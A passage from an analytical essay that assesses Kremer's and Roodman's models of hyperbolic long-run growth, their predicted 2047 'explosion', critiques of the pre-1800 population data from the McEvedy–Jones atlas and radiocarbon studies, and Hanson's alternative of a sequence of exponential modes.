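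Garfinkel's main criticism of the regressions is that they show only that population growth has increased. Suppose growth was slow and steady for thousands of years, then jumped to a new steady rate around the Industrial Revolution. Population was larger after the jump, so a regression over the whole period would find that larger populations grow faster, even with no loop between people and ideas. Data from before the jump would be a better test. When Garfinkel ran a similar regression on figures up to 1700, his range for B was roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth (B = 0) and excludes Kremer's value of 1.

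Kremer anticipates part of this criticism. He points out that population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to year 1 and by 0.073% a year from year 1 to 1600, so growth sped up before industrialization. But the acceleration was much weaker than his model predicts. His series has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in year 1 and 545 million in 1600, and the hyperbolic curve through these three points has a B of only about 0.26. A B near 1 therefore depends on the much faster growth that came later, and the evidence for even mild acceleration before 1600 depends on a few uncertain numbers.

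Roodman thinks Garfinkel's criticism goes too far, because Kremer also checked whether his errors behaved as random errors should. If he had fitted the wrong kind of curve, the data would tend to stay above it for several periods, then below it. The checks are only partly reassuring. The Durbin-Watson statistic, which is about 2 when successive errors are unrelated, is 0.86 and 0.89 for the two weighted estimates of B, so the errors do stay on one side of the curve for long stretches. Kremer suspects a break around 200 BCE, when his main source switches from archaeology to written records such as Roman and Chinese censuses. Allowing for that break and another in 1970 raises the statistic in his simpler regression to 1.73.

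Kremer also treats each period's disturbance as if it had no later effects, but in his own model, an epidemic that kills many people leaves fewer inventors and slows growth for centuries. Roodman considers Kremer's paper the only earlier one in this field to use proper statistical methods, but he regards its treatment of disturbances as inconsistent with its model, and he built his own model to remove the inconsistency.

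Even a perfect fit would not show that people were the cause, because the regressions estimate B, which combines ψ and φ, and different values of the two can produce the same B. In the extreme case, population has no effect on invention (ψ = 0), but each idea makes others so much easier to find that φ is 4. With α at 2/3, B is again 1. Kremer rejects this version because doubling the level of technology would then multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, and growth did not change nearly that much. He finds it implausible that φ was about 4 for most of history and has since fallen, but he cannot rule it out. To separate the effect of people from the effect of earlier ideas, he needed to compare places that started with similar technology but different numbers of people.

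### Regions that the rising sea cut off

Around 10,000 BCE, at the end of the last ice age, melting ice raised the sea level and flooded the land bridges that had joined the continents. People in the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, then had almost no contact with one another until European voyages after 1492. If all five regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more potential inventors. Kremer's model implies that the larger regions would have had better technology and denser populations by 1500.

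The last column shows the population densities the model gives when Kremer fits it to the Old World. The model starts from 0.031 people per square kilometre everywhere.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Density in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
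| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | not calculated |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World was the most advanced in 1500. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians, by the account Kremer relies on, lacked several tools that mainland Australians had, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. They had once made bone tools but lost the skill. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

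Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of the four regions still inhabited falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. These figures overstate the strength of the evidence because they treat every order as equally likely unless population matters. A larger area is also likely to contain more climates, minerals and kinds of plants and animals that people can domesticate, and any of these could put the regions in the same order. With only four or five regions, no statistical method can separate their effects from that of the number of inventors, and there are no other continents to test.

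The densities support the model less clearly than the ranking does. Tasmania's range overlaps Australia's figure, although Kremer points out that more than half of Australia is desert, so Tasmania was probably less densely populated than Australian land of the same quality. The model gives the Americas less than one-sixth of their estimated density, which is itself at the low end of available estimates. Even to match the Old World, Kremer needs population to have an effect on growth more than six times as large as in his regressions. He suggests several possible reasons, including that he treats the Old World as one unit even though very little technology crossed the Sahara. If population in 10,000 BCE was 10 million and sub-Saharan Africa counts as a separate region, the model's figure for the Americas rises to about 0.2.

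Tasmania and Flinders Island suggest that very small groups have trouble keeping the technology they inherit. This effect of population size differs from the one in Kremer's equations, where even a tiny group adds to its technology and never loses any. Losing technology this way could matter for a few thousand isolated people without mattering for a world of several hundred million.

The comparison also supports only the model's step from people to ideas. Larger regions would have pulled ahead even if φ were −2.1 and B were below zero, because larger populations starting from the same technology would still have found ideas faster.

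## Roodman's stochastic model of world output since 10,000 BCE

Roodman built his own statistical model to remove the inconsistency he saw in Kremer's treatment of random shocks, and fitted it to world output instead of population. He finished the paper in June 2020 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, so catalogues list it as Roodman (2026). The text still has its 2020 date, and the data end in 2019.

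Roodman calls the exercise an "outside view", a term he takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. An inside view of the world economy is a forecast based on its present circumstances. Population growth is slowing and poorer countries will eventually finish catching up with richer ones, so world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less. An outside view is based instead on how the growth rate has changed as the economy got bigger. Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people forecast more accurately when they use both. Roodman offers his results as a check on the inside view, without claiming that they should replace it.

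### How shocks feed into later growth

Von Foerster treated each gap between his curve and the population data as an isolated error, so a plague that killed a third of humanity would not change the curve's prediction for the next century. Kremer improved on this by predicting each period's growth from the population at the start of that period. But his method is inconsistent because he added a single random error to each period's average growth, however long the period was.

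For example, suppose output is 100, B is 1, and output would grow by 10% over the next five years without good or bad luck. Good luck adds 20 percentage points to five-year growth, and bad luck subtracts 20. If the good luck comes first, output rises to 130. The larger economy now has an underlying growth rate of 13%, so bad luck in the second period shrinks it by 7%, to 120.9. If the bad luck comes first, output falls to 90, the underlying rate drops to 9%, and good luck then raises output to 116.1. Under exponential growth, output would end at 117 in either order.

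When growth depends on size, early luck matters more than late luck. A single error term for a whole decade cannot represent this. Kremer's equation gives a different range of ten-year outcomes when it is applied to two five-year steps than when it is applied to a single ten-year step. This inconsistency matters for long-run data because the gaps between observations vary widely, from 5,000 years for the first gap in Roodman's series to about ten years for the last few.

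His solution is a stochastic differential equation, a rule for how something changes from one instant to the next when part of the change is random. Every longer period is an accumulation of instants, so the same rule gives the range of possible outcomes after one year or after 5,000. With world output as Y, the rule is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2)·dW

The first term represents reinvestment. Society puts part of its output into things that raise later output, and if B is positive, growth from this source speeds up as the economy gets larger. On its own, this term gives the hyperbolic equation. The second term is a constant percentage change. When δ is negative, it represents depreciation, as tools wear out and people forget skills. The third term adds noise, where dW is a random step, as likely to be up as down, and σ sets the typical size of the steps. Simulated histories with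 the same starting point and parameters can therefore turn out very differently. Roodman imagines one in which someone invents the wheel a thousand years early and another in which nobody invents it.

Roodman chose the power 1 + B/2 in the noise term for mathematical convenience. With this power, Y^(−B), which falls in a straight line under the simple hyperbola, follows a random process that the mathematician William Feller solved in 1951 and financial economists later adopted. He can then write an exact formula for the probability of each observation given the one before, and look for the parameter values that make the recorded history most likely.

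To test the method, Roodman simulated histories with a known B of 0.55 and tried to recover it. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 and almost no bias, while Kremer's method gave estimates with a standard deviation of 0.14. He acknowledges that theory guaranteed this result, because the simulated data came from his own model.

The noise term is convenient, but it prevents the size of the shocks from varying independently of B. Roodman warns that this may misrepresent how random economic history has been, and his preferred estimates suggest that it does. They imply that a typical yearly shock was about 0.5% of output in 10,000 BCE and about 10% in 2019. With shocks of 10%, world output should often have fallen from one year to the next, but in his data it fell only once between 1950 and 2019, by 0.7% in 2009.

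### Four estimates of B

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of his output series, varying the starting date and the number of observations after 1950. The earliest values in the series rely on rough population estimates and an assumed subsistence income. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Start of data | Data after 1950 | B | Modelled chance, at the start, of never exploding | Median explosion year, given output in 2019 |
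|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | every year | 0.52 (0.03) | 98% | 2060 (9) |
| 1 million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 61% | 2041 (7) |
| 10,000 BCE | every year | 0.43 (0.04) | 15% | 2073 (14) |
| 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | about 1 in 6 billion | 2047 (8) |

An "explosion" here is the finite-time singularity. Half of the simulated histories that continue from 2019 reach it by the median year.

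Roodman mildly prefers the last row. He starts in 10,000 BCE because language probably changed how ideas spread when it appeared 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, so the same parameters may not apply before and after. He uses ten-year gaps because booms and recessions make output swing around its trend. A year of fast growth tends to precede a slower one, which could make growth seem to depend less on size than it does.

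The effect of the yearly data may also be evidence against the model. These data make up 69 of the 97 observations in the third row and come from a period in which growth did not keep accelerating. If the model were right, adding them would make the estimate of B more precise without changing it much. Instead, they lower it from 0.55 to 0.43, more than two standard errors, and delay the median explosion date by 26 years.

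The estimates in the first row oddly imply a 98% chance that an economy the size of humanity's a million years ago would never take off. Only one of 99 simulated histories did. Roodman suggests that humanity may have been lucky, and that only a lucky species would be around to study the question. The explanation could also be that the model leaves out something important, which he is certain it does. It has no separate variables for population and income, so it cannot reproduce the Malthusian balance that kept early societies fairly stable.

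All four versions fit far better than an alternative without the reinvestment term, in which output grows or shrinks at one constant average rate. This rules out steady exponential growth over the whole 12,000 years, which few people would defend. The test did not include Garfinkel's alternative, in which growth was slow and steady and then jumped.

Roodman also uses B to estimate how easily existing ideas lead to new ones, which is φ in the notation used for Kremer's model. If technology raises the productivity of all other inputs, and doubling those inputs doubles output, a B of 0.55 corresponds to a φ of about 1.2, with a standard error of 0.18. Research productivity would then have been roughly constant over the long run. The estimate of φ from modern research data was −2.1. Roodman concludes that ideas may have become harder to find in the last 50 years without having done so over the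 whole of history. But the two estimates are hard to compare, because his depends on B and a simplified theory of production, while the modern one comes from direct measurements of research spending.

### Why explosion looks certain in the model

Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output a possibility instead of a certainty. In his preferred version of the model, the probability that output never becomes infinite, given its level in 2019, is about 1 in 10^69.

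The probability of avoiding an explosion is so small because depreciation hardly matters at modern levels of output. In the model, reinvestment and depreciation balance at a threshold of about $69 million a year, under the preferred estimates. World output in 2019 was $73.6 trillion, roughly a million times higher. The economy would avoid an explosion only if a long run of bad luck shrank output to near the threshold.

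This figure describes the equation's behavior and assumes that the equation will hold indefinitely with the same parameters. Even then, it is imprecise, since its standard error is nearly 50 times as large as the estimate. Roodman explains in his essay that his simulations include historical randomness and uncertainty about the parameters, but not uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure. This structural uncertainty is much larger. Anyone who thinks there is a 1% chance that the equation has stopped applying and that growth will stay moderate has to put the probability of no explosion at 1% or more.

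The same limitation applies to the date. Roodman's 95% confidence range of 16 years either side of 2047 describes how precisely the data determine the median year if the model is correct. The differences between the four rows of the table already cover most of that range.

### Errors in the ancient data

The oldest figures are the least certain, so Roodman gave them about a third of the weight of modern ones. He also tested how the results would change if all the figures were wrong in the same direction. He took margins of error from HYDE, a database that climate researchers use. The margins range from 1% for recent years to 100% for 10,000 BCE. When he lowered every figure in proportion to its margin, which cut the earliest by nearly two-thirds, B fell to 0.49 and the median explosion year moved to 2050. Raising the figures in the same way gave a B of 0.62 and a median of 2043.

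Errors of this kind therefore make little difference. The check is less informative about errors that would change the shape of the series, such as figures that were too low for 1000 BCE and too high for 1000 CE.

Roodman also fitted his model to an output series by the economist Brad De Long, who used another method to estimate early incomes. De Long's series ends in 2000, so Roodman cut his own off at the same date to compare them fairly. With Roodman's data, the estimate of B was 0.60 and the median explosion year was 2031. With De Long's, they were 0.52 and 2022.

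These results support his claim that the choice of series does not change the general picture, but the predicted date of the explosion has moved later as data were added. With data up to 2000, his model predicted it for 2031, 31 years away. With data up to 2019, the model predicted it for 2047, still 28 years away. The median explosion year from De Long's series has already passed.

### Where the model fails

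Roodman also calculated each observation's percentile in the range of outcomes that the model predicted from the previous observation. If the model is correct, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each should be independent of the one before. His preferred version passes the test for even spread, though he suspects that this may be only because 35 observations are too few to reveal a problem. It fails the test for independence, because consecutive percentiles tend to be high together or low together.

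Fitting the model only to the data before each observation makes the pattern easier to interpret. World output in 1820 was $741 billion, at the 95th percentile of the outcomes predicted from data up to 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits by then included the early industrial revolution. The observations since 1960 are all at low percentiles. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with earlier history and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than one would expect from the past.

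The recent misses are larger than their percentiles make them seem. With the preferred estimates, the model's median forecast from 2010 is that world output grows by about 75% by 2019, but it grew by 37%. That outcome still falls only around the lowest quarter of the predicted range because the noise term is so large for modern economies.

Roodman describes the fit more favorably, noting that actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of histories simulated from 10,000 BCE onwards. But one of the 20 simulated histories he plots explodes by 3000 BCE, and others have not exploded by 5000 CE. Because the range is so wide and the parameters were chosen to match the same data, staying near the middle is weak evidence that the model describes any particular century well.

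### Population and income per person

Roodman also fitted the model to world population, though he thinks it suits output better, because people need food and other products to produce more people. The estimate of B is 0.56, almost the same as for output and about half of Kremer's 1.03. The median explosion year is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. Roodman attributes the later date to the worldwide fall in birth rates, which has already slowed growth in the data. The fitted equation implies population growth of about 1.2% in 2019, close to the actual 1.1%. But it predicts that growth will then speed up, whereas in the United Nations' high projection it slows to 0.7% by 2100.

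The model fits income per person poorly, because that series was nearly flat for thousands of years and then rose steeply within a few centuries. Matching the sudden rise requires a B of 1.70 for the world average and 0.95 for France, which Roodman uses to represent the richest economies. With values this high, the typical simulation starting in 10,000 BCE explodes before 6600 BCE. Roodman also doubts that the model makes sense for this series, because societies invest total output, and income per person depends on both output and population.

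The model therefore fits output well largely because of the period when output and population rose together. This fit is much weaker evidence that living standards themselves grew hyperbolically.

### The growth rate behind the 2047 date

The formula for the time left before a singularity shows what the 2047 date assumes about the present. Ignoring noise, the time left is 1/(B × growth rate), so if B is 0.552 and the explosion is 28 years away, the growth rate must be

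1/(0.552 × 28) = 6.5% a year

World output grew 2.9% in 2019 and an average of about 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019. The assumed rate is roughly twice as high. Roodman's fitted equation gives an even higher rate for 2019, about 7.1%, but the random shocks delay the median explosion by about three years.

The mismatch arises because the model predicts growth only from the level of output, not from recent growth rates. World output in 2019 was 14 times its 1950 level, and the fitted relationship implies that an economy that large should grow at about 7%.

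If we start instead from the actual growth rate, the same B puts the singularity in about 2068 (49 years after 2019) at 3.7% growth, or about 2081 (62 years) at 2.9%. Under hyperbolic growth, the next doubling of the growth rate always takes half of the time left before the singularity, so going from 3.7% to 7.4% would take almost 25 years. The 2047 date would require most of this acceleration to have happened already. The later dates still require growth to have begun accelerating again, so they are not better forecasts.

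### Davidson's assessment and Roodman's conclusion

Davidson, who worked with Roodman at Open Philanthropy, points out that many simple curves fitted to the same data predict explosive growth within decades. In Roodman's series, growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the intervals had kept shrinking at that rate, the third would have taken about 50 years, and world output would have been growing at 30% a year by around 1960.

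Judging only by this acceleration and the steady growth of the last 150 years, Davidson would put more weight on steady growth when predicting the near future, because the evidence for it is more recent and of better quality. He would give the long-run acceleration more weight in longer-term predictions.

Most economists' forecasts are closer to the steady trend. In the survey Davidson relies on, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the organisers showed them growth data only for 1900 to 2000, so their answers may not reflect any view on the longer record.

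Davidson argues that growth slowed because the demographic transition broke the feedback loop between people and ideas. This is a stronger reason to discount the date, because Roodman's equation has no term for such a change. If Davidson is right, 2047 is an estimate of when growth would explode if the old loop still worked. In that case, the date is not independent evidence about when advanced AI will arrive, because AI is supposed to restore the loop.

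Roodman takes the model's infinities as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests, not as a forecast for 2047. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse, as it does in one of his simulations when growth uses up natural resources. He also thinks steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration, since the standard models produce steady growth by assuming that technology and population grow at constant rates.

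This conclusion is more modest than a predicted date, and the failed short-term predictions are weaker evidence against it. But it still depends on B being positive today. Most of the evidence for that comes from centuries in which extra output fed extra people, and an economy without that link could be considerably more stable.

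## How much is known about population and output before 1800

Most of the evidence for a positive B comes from the centuries with the worst data. Modern censuses began only in the late eighteenth century and became common in the nineteenth. For earlier dates, economists rely on estimates of world population, most of which come from two publications.

### Two sources and many copies

Economists take their three earliest population figures from a 1960 *Scientific American* article by the ecologist Edward Deevey: 125,000 people in one million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. For 10,000 BCE onwards they use the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases, and Richard Jones. Kremer joined the two sets of figures and added United Nations data from 1920 onwards.

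Other researchers then reused Kremer's population series. Charles Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, made two small changes to it. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, multiplied it by estimates of income per person to get world output. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) used De Long's output series and replaced only the population figures from before 10,000 BCE.

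The main alternative to De Long is the economic historian Angus Maddison's database. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a note on the website for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, found no other long-run estimates of world growth that came close to best practice. But Maddison also drew heavily on the atlas for the years before 1500.

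Because of this copying, agreement between the series is weaker evidence that they are accurate. All the population estimates De Long could find were close together, except one that put population around 5000 BCE about eight times higher. He warned that this did not mean they were correct, "just that they are the same".

### How the atlas filled its gaps

The economic historian Timothy Guinnane examined how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their population estimates in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021; published in the *Journal of Economic History* in 2023). McEvedy and Jones admitted that they sometimes guessed, writing that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." For Burma, they cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet they give population figures back to 400 BCE.

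Guinnane identifies four overlapping methods. One was to start from the earliest census and work backwards. This can succeed where good records of births and deaths survive, as they do for England from 1541, but few countries have them. The results are often suspiciously regular. In the atlas, Austria gains exactly 250,000 people in every half-century from 1650 to 1800.

Another method was to copy growth rates from places that seemed similar. The atlas gives Afghanistan half the population of Iran at every date before 1900, and it gives about a third of all countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. McEvedy and Jones also judged how many people a given kind of economy could support, so anyone who uses their population figures to measure economic success is partly measuring McEvedy and Jones's opinion of the economy.

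The fourth method matters most for the hyperbola. McEvedy and Jones believed that population had grown at a roughly constant rate until the late Middle Ages. They defended their total for the year 1 by saying it fitted better on the exponential curve that they thought everyone accepted. Guinnane quotes other scholars who call this "a dangerous circularity".

Economists often assume that measurement errors are random, and Kremer argued that random errors would make his result harder to find. Guinnane shows that the errors in the atlas are not random. For example, McEvedy and Jones rounded large populations more coarsely than small ones. Portugal's population grows by 39% in the fifteenth century according to the atlas, but the unrounded figure could be anywhere from about 20% to about 60%. Rounding hardly affects world totals, which are the figures Kremer used. The copied growth rates and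 the adjustment to an exponential curve are more serious problems for those totals.

Maddison corrected some of these figures. He doubled the population estimate for Peru in the year 1000 and more than doubled the one for the future United States in 1500. But he changed only 23% of the atlas's figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. He also preferred the atlas's estimates for Africa because they assumed "a more dynamic growth process" than older estimates did, although neither he nor the atlas gave independent evidence of that growth.

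### Theories built into the other series

Deevey's figures have the opposite bias. In the early draft *Population and Technology*, Birchenall (2007) explains that Deevey assumed people had occupied more and more land over the past million years and had lived more and more densely on it, and argues that these assumptions produce rising growth rates by construction. The second assumption is doubtful, because present-day foragers live less densely in temperate regions than in tropical ones, so early humans may have lived less densely as they left Africa. Deevey later wrote that his treatment "was not very professional".

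Estimating output requires income per person as well as population, and De Long used a theory to estimate early incomes. Between 1820 and the Second World War, world population grew faster when average income was higher. Each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. De Long assumed, as Malthus would have, that population grew faster because people lived further above subsistence. He then used this relationship to estimate income before 1820 from population growth.

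De Long's method can give odd results. Kremer's series shows no population growth in the thirteenth century, so the method gives an income of $331 in 1300, slightly below its figure of $340 for one million BCE. De Long's output series also cannot be used to test whether extra income led to extra people, because he assumed that it did.

De Long's preferred series also adjusts for new kinds of goods. He estimated that three-quarters of modern spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth of income since then by four. World output grows by about 2.8% a year from 1800 to 2000 with this adjustment and 2.1% without it. The adjusted series, which Hanson used, therefore shows a stronger modern acceleration.

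Roodman simply assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year in 10,000 BCE. De Long's figure for that date is $93, or $344 without the adjustment for new goods. Nobody has measured any of these incomes. As long as a series holds income at subsistence, output grows at the same rate as population, so the output figures add no information to the population figures. Roodman's check against De Long's series was therefore limited, since both begin with the same 4 million people.

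### How one number creates the acceleration

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel concluded that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all came from "a single speculative paragraph" in a much older book. Much of the apparent acceleration before 1500 also depends on the population estimate for the year 1. Christiano, summarising Garfinkel's document, wrote that this acceleration could disappear if the estimate were off by a factor of 1.5.

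A short calculation confirms this. The table uses Kremer's figures of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 425 million in 1500, and changes only the number in between. The lowest and highest values for that number are the lowest and highest published estimates that Kremer lists.

| Population in year 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Yearly growth, year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 133 million | 0.035% | 0.077% |
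| 170 million (Kremer's choice) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million (1.5 times higher) | 0.042% | 0.034% |
| 300 million | 0.043% | 0.023% |

With the lowest estimate, growth more than doubles after the year 1. With the highest, it falls by almost half.

Kremer's figure of 170 million for the year 1 comes from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, and they defended it by appealing to an exponential curve. Kremer thought their theory would bias the data against his model, but for this date it seems to have helped him. A higher figure would have meant little or no growth in the first millennium, so their choice of a lower one left more growth for the centuries after the year 1.

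Garfinkel's regressions are similarly fragile. His range for B before 1700, about −0.2 to 0.5, comes from weighting every period equally. He also ran regressions that started in 10,000 BCE, added later observations one at a time, and gave longer periods more weight. In these, B was significantly above zero for most end dates, but mostly because of one observation, the period from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when population in Kremer's series rises only from 4 million to 5 million. Without that observation, B was not clearly above zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution. Birchenall had also found that the evidence for a hyperbola weakened sharply once he left out modern data.

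Roodman replied that Garfinkel had focused on whether B equals 1, although any value above zero gives hyperbolic growth, and Garfinkel accepted the point. His range for B includes many positive values, so it does not show that early growth was exponential. The data could hardly have shown that anyway, because the people who compiled them had partly assumed exponential growth.

### Using radiocarbon dates to count people

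Archaeologists also study early populations by counting dated remains, such as charcoal from fires and bones from meals. Laboratories can estimate the age of these remains because living things take in carbon, a small part of which is radioactive and decays at a known rate after they die. More people should leave more remains, so the number from each century is a rough guide to how many people lived then.

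Each measurement gives a range of possible calendar dates, some more likely than others. Researchers add the ranges together to produce a curve for a region, called a summed probability distribution. They also correct for the loss of older remains, which have had more time to decay or wash away. The curve shows relative changes in population, but not the number of people.

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, applied this method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the forager population there grew by about 0.041% a year, with a standard error of 0.003 percentage points. At that rate a population doubles every 1,700 years. Earlier studies had found similar long-run rates in Australia, in North America as a whole, and in Europe, where people were farming or taking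 up farming. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming did not raise the long-run growth rate, and that climate or human biology probably controlled it. In a commentary on the study, *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, Bettinger (2016) agreed that careful work with radiocarbon dates could give reliable results.

Steady growth is hard to reconcile with the hyperbolic account. At 0.041% a year, the population of Wyoming and Colorado would have risen about 17-fold in 7,000 years. With a B of 0.55, that rise should have increased the growth rate nearly fivefold, but Zahid and colleagues found no such trend. A defender of Kremer could answer that two states are too small a unit, because his model applies to the whole population that shares ideas.

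The similarity in growth rates between continents is also less informative than it looks. In Kremer's comparison of isolated regions, population density grew by about 0.044% a year in the Old World and 0.021% in the Americas from 10,000 BCE to 1500. Over 11,500 years, that small gap compounds to make the Old World about 13 times as dense as the Americas. Zahid and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.05% for North America, plus or minus 0.03 percentage points, which is too imprecise to rule out Kremer's 0.021%.

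They also report that published population estimates, compiled without radiocarbon data, give the same growth rate. But those estimates come from Kees Klein Goldewijk and colleagues' HYDE database, which draws partly on McEvedy and Jones, who assumed steady growth.

### Did farming speed up growth?

Other archaeologists have found that population rose quickly when farming arrived. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* combines radiocarbon curves with the ages of skeletons in cemeteries, where a high share of young people suggests a high birth rate. Both show major growth with the first farmers, and the radiocarbon curves then show collapses in many parts of Europe. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* finds a marked increase in population in the central Mediterranean around 8,100 years ago, when farming began there.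 *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* finds that population growth on the Japanese island of Kyushu changed about 100 years after the first evidence of rice farming.

In eastern North America, by contrast, population grew before people domesticated plants. Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) describes work by Brian Codding and Elic Weitzel, who used more than 3,500 dates. They found that population nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept growing rapidly until 5,200 years ago, shortly before domestication began there. This fits the idea that larger populations produce new technology, though it could also mean that crowded people turned to farming because wild food was running short.

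These findings may be compatible with a constant long-run rate. Zahid and colleagues measured averages over thousands of years and found short-term swings more than ten times as fast. A boom of a few centuries followed by a collapse would barely affect such an average. According to the Kyushu study, its growth rates are also higher than those from longer studies because it covers a short time span, so the rates are not directly comparable.

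There is a more basic disagreement about what the curves measure. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) note that most foraging peoples studied in recent times grew by 1% to 3% a year. At such rates, 100 people would become billions in less than 2,000 years, so early populations must have crashed repeatedly. They simulated a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 imaginary radiocarbon dates from it, and built the usual curve from those dates. The cycles disappeared, leaving only the long-term average.

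The curves are still useful despite this, because the hyperbola concerns the average, but their meaning changes. Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue that the average follows the amount of food the environment provides, and that forager populations could not keep growing unless that amount increased. If so, long-run growth among foragers would reflect a warmer climate more than better technology, and would provide little evidence about Kremer's loop between people and ideas.

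The correction for lost material adds some uncertainty. By a rough calculation from the formula Zahid and colleagues used, omitting the correction would raise their growth rate from 0.041% to about 0.053%. Changes in how people lived could cause larger errors. Christiano doubts that the method can track growth while people are changing what they make and leave behind, as they do when foragers become farmers. The European study allows for this by assuming that a farming site had two to eight times as many people as a foraging site. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are almost useless for deciding between steady and accelerating growth.

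Garfinkel also looked at studies of "effective population size", which geneticists estimate from the genetic diversity of living people. A commenter pointed out that this number can fall while the real population grows, for example when one group wipes out and replaces another. Garfinkel agreed that such data probably could not reveal past growth.

### What large errors cannot change

Even if estimates of early population are badly wrong, population clearly grew much more slowly before 1500 than it has since 1800. If Kremer's figure for 10,000 BCE were ten times too high and his figure for 1500 ten times too low, population would have risen from 400,000 to 4.25 billion between those dates. Nobody believes it rose that much, but even then its average growth would have been only 0.08% a year, compared with about 1% since 1800.

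Christiano relies on this contrast in his reply to Garfinkel. He accepts that the figures for the year 1 may be wrong by a factor of two or more, and that this removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. But he thinks it also removes evidence against it, because estimated growth between the years 1 and 1500 was slower than a hyperbola would predict. Without those data, he thinks people should rely on their prior beliefs and the obvious acceleration over longer periods. He considers continuous acceleration the simpler starting assumption.

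This is a fair defence against the claim that the data refute the hyperbola, but it does little to help anyone use the history to persuade a sceptic, who can start from a different assumption. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth* on his blog Cold Takes, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. He writes that if better data ruled the pattern out, the theoretical case that AI could cause explosive growth would remain, but his overall argument would be somewhat weaker.

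The evidence is better for more recent periods. Garfinkel is fairly confident that population grew much faster between 1500 and 1800 than between 1200 and 1500. In Kremer's series, it grew by 0.25% a year in the later period and 0.06% a year in the earlier one. The exact path is still uncertain because most countries had no census. Part of the rise may also have come from a single event, the spread of American crops such as maize and potatoes. Income is less certain than population even in this period. Maddison assumed that income per person did not change in Asia and Africa from 1500 to 1820 and grew by 0.2% a year in western Europe.

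The only secure finding for the period from 10,000 BCE to 1500 is that growth was very slow on average. The surviving evidence cannot show whether growth was speeding up, and any value of B fitted to those years alone depends heavily on how a few authors chose to fill gaps in the data.

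## One accelerating trend or a few separate revolutions

Growth was slow before 1500 and fast after 1800, but a hyperbola is only one way to connect the two periods. The growth rate may instead have been roughly steady within each era and jumped twice, first when people took up farming and again when they industrialised. History would then show two unusual events instead of a trend, which would be weaker evidence that growth will speed up again.

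### Hanson's exponential modes

Robin Hanson gave this alternative a mathematical form in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). Roodman credits him as the first to study economic output, rather than population, over such a long period. Hanson used De Long's output series but started it two million years ago, with about 10,000 people.

Hanson's first model adds several exponentials, each with its own starting size and constant growth rate. One that starts tiny but grows fast makes almost no difference for a long time and then overtakes the rest. He thinks of the exponentials as old and new sectors of the economy. Farming peoples, for example, seem to have multiplied for several thousand years before they produced most of the world's output.

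Hanson needed a sum of four exponentials to fit the data, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. Three of the exponentials correspond to foraging, farming and industry, but the 58-year one has no obvious meaning. Hanson thinks it appears because the change from farming to industry was slower than a sum of the other three would produce. If an economy that doubles every 15 years overtakes one that doubles every 860, most of the rise in the growth rate happens within about a century. In Roodman's series, the rise from 0.3% to 3% a year took about 500 years.

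Hanson therefore preferred a second model, which combines an old and a new sector as

output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. When a = 1, it is the simple sum. A higher value means the new sector replaces the old one, so the change is sharper. A value near 0 means each sector relies on the other, so the change is gradual. With this formula, three modes were enough, and the average error was 1.7%.

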